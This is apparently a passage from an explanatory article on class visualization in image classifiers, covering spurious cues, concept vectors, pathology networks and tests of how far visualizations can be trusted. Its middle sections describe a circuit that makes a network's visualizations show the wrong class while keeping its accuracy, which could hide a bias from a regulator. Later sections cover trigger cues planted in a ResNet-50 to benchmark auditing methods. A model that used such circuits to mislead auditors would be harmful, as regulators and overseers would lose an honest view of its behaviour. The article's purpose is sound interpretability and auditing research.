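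They also trained networks to rely less on context, partly by adding noise outside the object. Accuracy on images with noisy surroundings rose by 12 percentage points, and accuracy on ordinary photographs did not fall. Much of the context that helps a normally trained network is therefore not needed to reach the same accuracy.

### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) makes the most direct use of visualization to find spurious cues. It defines a cue as harmful if the cue alone makes the classifier predict the class when the object is absent. For example, a bird feeder is a harmful cue if the classifier labels a photograph of a feeder with no hummingbird "hummingbird".

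They did not maximize the whole logit. In the training photographs, a feeder is clearly visible with about 15% of the hummingbirds, and another 15% show part of one. An image made from the whole logit could mix the feeder with feathers, beaks and flowers, or leave it out. They therefore split the logit into parts with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of weighted features that vary most among the hummingbird photographs. The logit then becomes

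hummingbird logit = average over the training photographs + component 1 + component 2 + …

One component may be large for photographs with feeders and another for photographs with red flowers. Neuhaus and colleagues again used a robust ResNet-50. They visualized each component by starting from a grey image and maximizing that component alone for 200 steps, while limiting how far the image could change. For one hummingbird component, the resulting image showed a feeder and no bird.

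The missing bird is unsurprising, because the objective rewarded only the part of the logit associated with feeders. The softmax probability that the network gave the finished image was more revealing. The optimizer had not maximized this probability, so a high value meant that the cue was enough for the network to favor the class over all others, even without the object. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore used the probability as a filter. They visualized 128 components per class, maximizing part of the logit each time, and kept the ten whose images had the highest probability for that class.

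A person then examined the ten images for each class, along with training photographs and heatmaps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person had checked the results, 322 cues in 233 classes remained. The counts from the three searches are:

| Search | Classes examined | Features or components judged | Judged to be spurious | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
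| Singla and Feizi | 232 | 1,160 | 160 | 93 |
| Singla and colleagues | 1,000 | 5,000 | 630 | 357 |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | 1,000 | 10,000 | 322 | 233 |

The last row has fewer cues partly because the criteria were stricter. Neuhaus and colleagues required the generated image to show mainly the cue, whereas crowd workers in the other searches only had to decide that a feature lay outside the object. Starting from grey also matters, because exaggerating a feeder that is already in a photograph shows that the feature responds to feeders, while drawing one on a grey background requires the network itself to contain enough information to produce it.

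### Photographs that show only the cue

Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained a cue but not the object. They ranked the nine million photographs in OpenImages, another public collection, by the size of the relevant component. The highest-ranked photographs included graffiti that classifiers labelled "freight car" and plants that they labelled "koala". All four classifiers in this first test gave these labels, including three trained without adversarial training. In some photographs of bees on a feeder, the classifiers chose "hummingbird" even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

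A jet of water helps distinguish a fireboat from most other boats, but it also led the network to label many fountains "fireboat". Jets appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats in the training photographs.

For a wider test, they collected 75 photographs for each of 100 cues and compared them with ordinary test photographs of the corresponding class. The score is the chance that a random photograph of, say, a hummingbird gets a higher hummingbird probability than a random photograph showing only the cue. A perfect score is 1, and 0.5 means that the classifier's probability cannot distinguish the two groups. Some of the average scores were:

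| Network | Additional training data | Score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | None | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | None | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | None | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 0.917 | 0.925 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet that has separate classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders and eucalyptus. Pretraining on it improved the scores but did not eliminate the problem.

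The correction requires no retraining. It removes a cue's component from the logit whenever that component is positive, so a feeder can no longer raise the hummingbird logit in this way. The correction improved the robust network's score considerably. This supports the interpretation of the images, because removing the component they depict reduced the errors they suggested. For the other networks, Neuhaus and colleagues had to find a matching direction among different features, and the improvement was much smaller.

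The robust network lost 0.6 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. Some of the newly misclassified photographs were of "balance beam" and "puck", where cropping often removes the object. The network had been getting these right from the surroundings alone, a shortcut that helped test accuracy but did not involve recognizing the object.

The scores don't measure how often these errors occur in everyday use, because the collection includes only photographs that fooled at least two of four classifiers. All four were convolutional networks, which may have made the collection easier for transformers such as ViT-B. The robust ResNet-50 may have scored low partly because its own components were used to rank the photographs. But the robust network from Singla and Feizi's work, which was not used to choose them, scored almost as low, at 0.651.

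### Boats with water and cars with roads

*Probing the Probes* (2025) compares two ways of learning concept vectors, which are directions among a network's internal features that are supposed to represent concepts such as "boat" or "horse". In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, visualization showed more background with one method than with the other.

The usual way to find a concept vector is to train a small linear classifier on the network's features, using photographs labelled by whether they contain the concept. The study used 50 photographs with the concept and 50 without. The alternative was to use outlines of the objects, so the vector had to predict which positions in the photograph belonged to the object.

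To visualize a vector, the researchers started from a random image and adjusted it to align its features as closely as possible with the vector. The images for vectors learned from labels showed boats with more water, cars with more road, and horses with more grass or hay than the images for vectors learned from outlines. The image prior, random transformations, was the same for both kinds of vector, so it cannot easily explain the difference.

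The follow-up tests covered 148 concepts. In one test, the researchers kept the objects but replaced the backgrounds with random ones. They also measured how much of the positive evidence for a concept came from the object itself.

| Vector learned from | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Share of positive evidence on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16% |
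| Outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23% |

The vectors learned from labels were much more accurate than those learned from outlines on ordinary photographs, where water helps to identify a boat. With random backgrounds, their accuracy fell nearly to the 50% expected from guessing, and the vectors learned from outlines did slightly better. Water was therefore a helpful cue in the first test but a spurious one in the second. Neither kind of vector did well with random backgrounds, perhaps partly because the pasted objects looked unnatural.

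The researchers also trained vectors without any examples of the concept. For "horse", they collected photographs without horses that a horse vector had misclassified as containing one, and trained a new vector to recognize those photographs. Averaged over all the concepts, these new vectors were 74% accurate at detecting the real concept, compared with 81% for the standard ones. When the researchers subtracted the new "car" vector from the standard one, the roads and vegetation in the car visualization became much fainter.

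Heatmaps showed that vectors for "building" often relied on the upper corners of a photograph, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. This cue was hard to detect in the generated images.

These results are about the concept vectors, not the ResNet-50's own classes. They show that the network's features contain information about water and roads, and that a small classifier trained on labels will use it. The network's own logit for a kind of boat may depend on water more or less than that classifier does.

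### Tissue that pathologists could name

In medicine, a misleading cue could affect a diagnosis. Singla and colleagues mention a pneumonia detector that learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan. Gustav and colleagues visualized the classes of a pathology network in 2026 but did not report a cue of this kind.

Their network was UNI, a vision transformer for microscope images, with an added layer that output a logit for each class. One version distinguished nine types of bowel tissue, and another distinguished eleven cancers. Starting from random images in a Fourier parameterization, they maximized the logits and found that this gave the most coherent and recognizable images. They don't report figures for the alternatives.

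Many of the images showed features of the class itself. Those for fat tissue had large, empty-looking cells with thin walls, and those for lymphocytes had many small, dense nuclei. The images for cancers of the colon, lung and prostate all contained similar gland-like structures. These structures are real features of the cancers, so they aren't spurious, but like the features hartebeests share with impalas, they don't help tell the classes apart.

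In a follow-up test, four pathologists tried to name the class of each image. For the bowel tissues, their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), fell from 0.75 on real scans to 0.31 on the generated images. They had particular trouble separating smooth muscle from the connective tissue around a tumour, which also look alike under a microscope. Agreement was even lower for the eleven cancers.

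This tests whether the images are recognizable, not whether the network relies on misleading cues. A pathologist could name the tumour in an image whose colours reflected one hospital's staining method without noticing that the colours also raised the logit. Gustav and colleagues standardized the colours of the bowel photographs but not the cancer photographs, although random colour changes during training should have made the network less sensitive to staining. To look for such a cue, they could digitally restain the cancer photographs and measure how the logits change, or test the network on slides from hospitals that contributed no training data.

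## How far can a class visualization be trusted as evidence of what a classifier uses?

The arms in Google's dumbbell images suggest that the network used arms to recognize dumbbells. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The image shows arms.
2. The arms raise the score that the optimizer maximized.
3. Arms also raise that score in real photographs.
4. They raise it enough, compared with the scores of rival classes, to affect the classifier's answers.

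The image is good evidence that arms are there and some evidence that they raised the score. It is much weaker evidence about photographs and the classifier's answers.

### How each premise can fail

People may misread the image. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) showed volunteers panels of 100 generated images for each of 995 AlexNet classes and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. The volunteers answered yes 71% of the time, compared with about 21% for units inside the network. For 59% of the classes, at least four in five viewers saw a common object. The names they gave for these classes nearly always fitted, although "drink" counted as correct for a wine glass. The images came from a strong image generator, which makes objects easier to recognize, and naming the main object is easier than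 noticing a cue beside it.

A cue such as an arm may appear in the image without having raised the score, because the image prior can add things too. A simple check is to erase the arm from the generated image and compute the score again. Even if the score drops, the visible arm may not be the reason. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, point out that a generated feature may look meaningful to people but affect the network through a hidden pattern. Pasting in an arm from a photograph would help show whether the arm itself or a hidden pattern raised the score.

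A cue that influences the classifier in a generated image may not do so in photographs. The optimizer can repeat a cue many times or exaggerate it beyond anything a camera records, and the network may respond differently to such extremes.

Finally, a cue can raise the logit in photographs without changing any answers. Suppose an arm adds 1 to the dumbbell logit and nothing to any other. The arm changes the answer if the dumbbell logit would otherwise trail the highest other logit by 0.5, but not if it would lead by 6. If the arm also adds 1 to that other logit, the answer stays the same in both cases. Measuring how much a classifier depends on a cue therefore requires knowing how often the cue changes the answer, which a single image cannot show.

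### A network with swapped visualizations

A class visualization can be completely misleading about how a network classifies photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered a trained GoogLeNet so that each class's visualization showed a different class, while the network still classified photographs almost as well as before.

Their method relies on a small extra network that detects whether the input is a photograph or an image from a visualization run. They trained it on the ImageNet photographs and on 472,500 images from various stages of optimization. The task is easy because the optimization starts from noise and never produces anything close to a photograph. The detector classified 99.5% of new images correctly.

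The detector then controls which of two signals reaches the output. For the class "feather", with donuts as the decoy, the altered output is

max(0, donut − kE) + max(0, feather − k(1 − E))

Here "donut" and "feather" are the original outputs for those classes, both assumed to be non-negative. E is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualization, and k is a number larger than either output. Suppose k = 100 and a photograph has a feather output of 12 and a donut output of 3. The first term is max(0, 3 − 100), which is 0, and the second is 12, so the network gives its usual feather output. During a visualization E is 0, so only the donut term remains, and its gradient leads the optimizer to a donut.

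Geirhos and colleagues repeated this for every class, so that visualizing any class produced the visualization of the class 100 places away in the list. The detector's occasional mistakes reduced accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

The circuit alters the logits, but maximizing softmax probabilities instead would not have helped. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but this circuit swaps logits between classes for generated images, which swaps the probabilities too. A different image prior might produce images that the detector misclassifies as photographs, although someone who expected that prior could train the detector on it.

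A second method, which needs no detector, relies on the fact that visualizations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added filters that are inactive at the activation levels photographs reach but determine the visualization above those levels. In one hidden layer of a ResNet-50, all 512 units then had nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change.

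Both methods require access to the network. A company could use them to hide a bias from a regulator, but nothing in ordinary training favours such a circuit. Still, the methods prove that a network's visualizations can look like almost anything, however it behaves on photographs.

### Do visualizations and photographs activate the same features?

Geirhos and colleagues then tested an unaltered GoogLeNet. If a visualization of "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize photographs of cats, it should activate many of the same units as those photographs do. They made ten visualizations for each of ten random classes and compared the activations in every layer with those for correctly classified photographs.

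They measured similarity by rank correlation, which is high when two images activate the same units most strongly. They then rescaled it so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0, so a cat visualization resembled photographs of cats about as little as it resembled photographs of airplanes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

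Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. Some difference between the activations for the two kinds of image is harmless in early layers, which respond to edges and textures, but the mismatch extended into layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects. However, the measure may exaggerate the problem because it compares activations position by position. An image filled with small copies of a cat's face could score low even if every copy had the right features.

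The late rise in similarity is also ambiguous, because maximizing the class output means the layers just below it must contain something that supports the class, whatever the image looks like. The test covered only one visualization method, applied to logits. Running it on images made by maximizing log-probabilities or with a stronger prior would be useful.

### Predicting what a network responds to

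Another test of a visualization is whether it helps people predict a network's behaviour. Most controlled studies of this kind concern hidden units. The test would be too easy for classes, because people can guess which of two photographs scores higher for "dumbbell" without seeing a visualization.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed ten participants images that activated a feature map in GoogLeNet very strongly or very weakly. The participants then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Some example images came from the optimization method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, and others were ImageNet photographs.

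Photographs worked better, but if a unit responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it will also show dogs' faces, and a viewer can't tell which matters. Generated images are supposed to isolate the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim with 323 online participants. They made two versions of a photograph, each with a plain square covering a different part, and asked which version activated the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit responds to eyes should choose the version with the eyes uncovered.

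| Task | With generated images | With photographs or other examples | With no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the photograph that activates the unit | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| The same, with one example image | about 65% | 73% | not tested |
| Choose the less harmful square | 68% | 66–67% | 60% |

Guessing gives 50% in every row. In the test with squares, generated images helped a little, but no more than photographs did, so the supposed advantage in isolating causes did not appear. The squares may have been too large to reveal it, since each was 90 pixels wide and could hide both an eye and much of the face.

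*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first task to 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs were more helpful than generated images in every network. Adversarial training made a ResNet-50's generated images more helpful, but photographs were still much more helpful.

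They also made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by having participants compare photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the most extreme ones. With generated images, participants' accuracy dropped almost to chance. The visualizations had helped people recognize the most extreme photographs but helped very little with photographs that were only slightly less extreme.

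### An extreme is not a range

A class visualization has the same limitation, because it shows only where a score is highest. Geirhos and colleagues proved a theorem about this limitation. Suppose a score always lies between 0 and 1, and someone knows which images reach those two values. Predicting 0.5 for every other image is never wrong by more than 0.5. No method can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because there is always another network with the same two extreme images for which the method is wrong by at least 0.5 on some image.

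The theorem is about the worst case. Trained networks may be more regular than it allows, and the participants in the experiments did beat chance. But a much simpler function already shows the problem. Suppose a classifier recognizes boats by either sails or oars, and its boat logit is

the larger of 3 × sail and 2 × oars

where each feature can be at most 1. The highest possible logit is 3, which requires a full sail. Adding oars to that image changes nothing, so the optimizer has no reason to draw them. A photograph of a rowing boat nevertheless gets its whole boat score from the oars.

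Running the optimizer from several different starting images may help. If one of them contains more of the oar feature, only the oars affect the logit at first, and the optimizer produces an image of oars with a logit of 2. A researcher who keeps only the highest-scoring image would discard this one. Some methods reward a set of images for differing from one another, which should also produce an image of oars.

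The choice of objective also affects which cues appear. Even if sails and oars each add to the logit, an optimizer that maximizes the log-probability may stop at the sail because the log-probability saturates. The logit is therefore the safer choice for showing many cues, although the strongest may still crowd out the rest.

Photographs with high scores cover more of the range, but the selection depends on where the researcher sets the cutoff. Zhou and colleagues warn that most of the selected photographs may score just above the cutoff, so a slightly different cutoff would replace many of them. This is partly why they prefer samples from a distribution that shifts smoothly towards higher scores.

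### Planting a cue and looking for it

In an ordinary classifier, nobody knows the full list of cues, so it is hard to tell how many a visualization has missed. Casper and colleagues avoided this problem by planting 12 cues in a ResNet-50 themselves. They trained the network further on ImageNet after altering or relabelling a small fraction of the photographs, and the cues were of three kinds:

| Kind of cue | Example | How often a cue of this kind produced the planted label |
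|---|---|---|
| Small picture pasted in | Smiley emoji → "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole photograph | Elephant skin → "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object already in the photograph | Fork → "cicada" | 31–43% |

They then applied nine methods that generate or assemble images to reveal what triggers a class. For each method, 100 people looked at its ten best images for each cue and chose the cue from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. The best method reached 49% on average, and no method revealed the style cues. People who saw the images from all nine methods together did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

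Two of the nine methods maximized the logit of the target class and differed only in how they represented the image. The one that used a Fourier parameterization, the usual choice for class visualizations, showed no convincing success, while the one that generated the image with a small network was among the best. The image prior can therefore determine whether a cue appears at all, even with the same objective. The benchmark did not compare logits with probabilities.

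The failures with style cues are relevant to medical images because a hospital's staining method affects a whole microscope slide, much as a style affects a whole photograph. If visualizations have the same weakness there, a pathologist might see no sign of the staining in them, even if the network relied on it.

Casper and colleagues caution that real cues may be harder to find than planted ones, which tend to be unusually strong, and that the eight options gave people a hint they would not have in practice. But 12 cues are a small sample, and the researchers kept only the ten best-scoring images out of 100, which could have removed images of a weaker cue, like the oars in the boat example.

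Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods, an alternative to class visualization, on photographs that contained a planted picture. Most struggled to locate the picture better than a simple edge detector did.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry in a follow-up competition beat the 49% record. Entrants could also use any method to try to identify four secret cues in the same network: a spoon for "lawn mower", a carrot for "drum", a chair for "coho salmon" and a potted plant for "punching bag". Two of the five entries identified all four cues, two identified three, and one identified only the spoon.

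The two perfect entries used very different methods. One trained an image generator to make small pictures that changed a photograph's label to the target class, with a penalty if the pictures resembled that class. The other generated no images. It ranked words by how strongly the corresponding concepts affected the class score, then picked out the words whose concepts mattered more in the altered network than in a normal one. Both methods looked for a class's unexpected features and ignored its ordinary ones. Both also compared the altered network with a normal one, which is rarely available in practice.

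Another entrant team, Tagade and Rumbelow, had previously maximized logits and found that this tended to hide planted cues behind the stronger features the network had learned from ordinary photographs. They switched to an objective based on the direction of the activations instead of their size, but the ordinary features still tended to dominate. An image for "cicada" may therefore show wings and legs but no fork, even though the network has learned to treat forks as evidence for cicadas, so a cue's absence from the image is weak evidence that the classifier ignores it.

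### Checking a suspected cue

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations for exploration but not confirmation. In practice, this means using the generated images to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses on photographs.

The first step is to make several visualizations of the class, using at least two objectives and two image priors, with several starting images for each combination. The class's logit and its difference from a rival class's logit are a useful pair of objectives, because a cue that appears only with the logit may be shared by both classes. Visualizations of a few unrelated classes, made in the same way, serve as controls. If the suspected cue appears in those too, it probably comes from the prior or from something that raises every logit. A cue that appears in all the visualizations of the target class but not in the controls is a better hypothesis, but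 the images all come from the same network, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The next step is to state the hypothesis as a prediction, such as "removing the arm lowers the probability of 'dumbbell'", and test it on photographs that played no part in forming it. The test involves removing the cue from photographs of the class and adding it to photographs of other classes. Every edit needs a control edit of the same size elsewhere in the photograph, because editing alone can change a classifier's output. Unedited photographs that happen to contain only the object or only the cue provide a valuable second test.

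A test on only a few photographs can miss a real cue. In the benchmark, forks made the network classify only 30.8% of test photographs as "cicada", although the cue was certainly there. A test on a single photograph would most likely show no change of label. With five photographs, the chance of seeing no change in any of them would still be about 16%, if the results are independent.

For each edit, record the change in the target's probability and whether the top label changed, and then compare accuracy over the whole set. It also helps to record the log-odds, because saturation can hide the effect of a cue on the probability. Here is what happens when the same cue adds 2 to the log-odds in three photographs:

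| Probability without the cue | Probability with the cue |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.9986 |

Probability alone makes the cue seem to matter only in the middle row. Accuracy shows how often the cue affects the final answer, and the log-odds show whether the classifier responds to it at all.

If removing the cue changes very little, the classifier may still use it as a backup. For example, it may not need an arm when the whole dumbbell is visible. This can be tested by covering the weights at both ends and again comparing photographs with and without the arm. If the arm makes a large difference only when the weights are hidden, the classifier relies on it when the dumbbell is hard to see.
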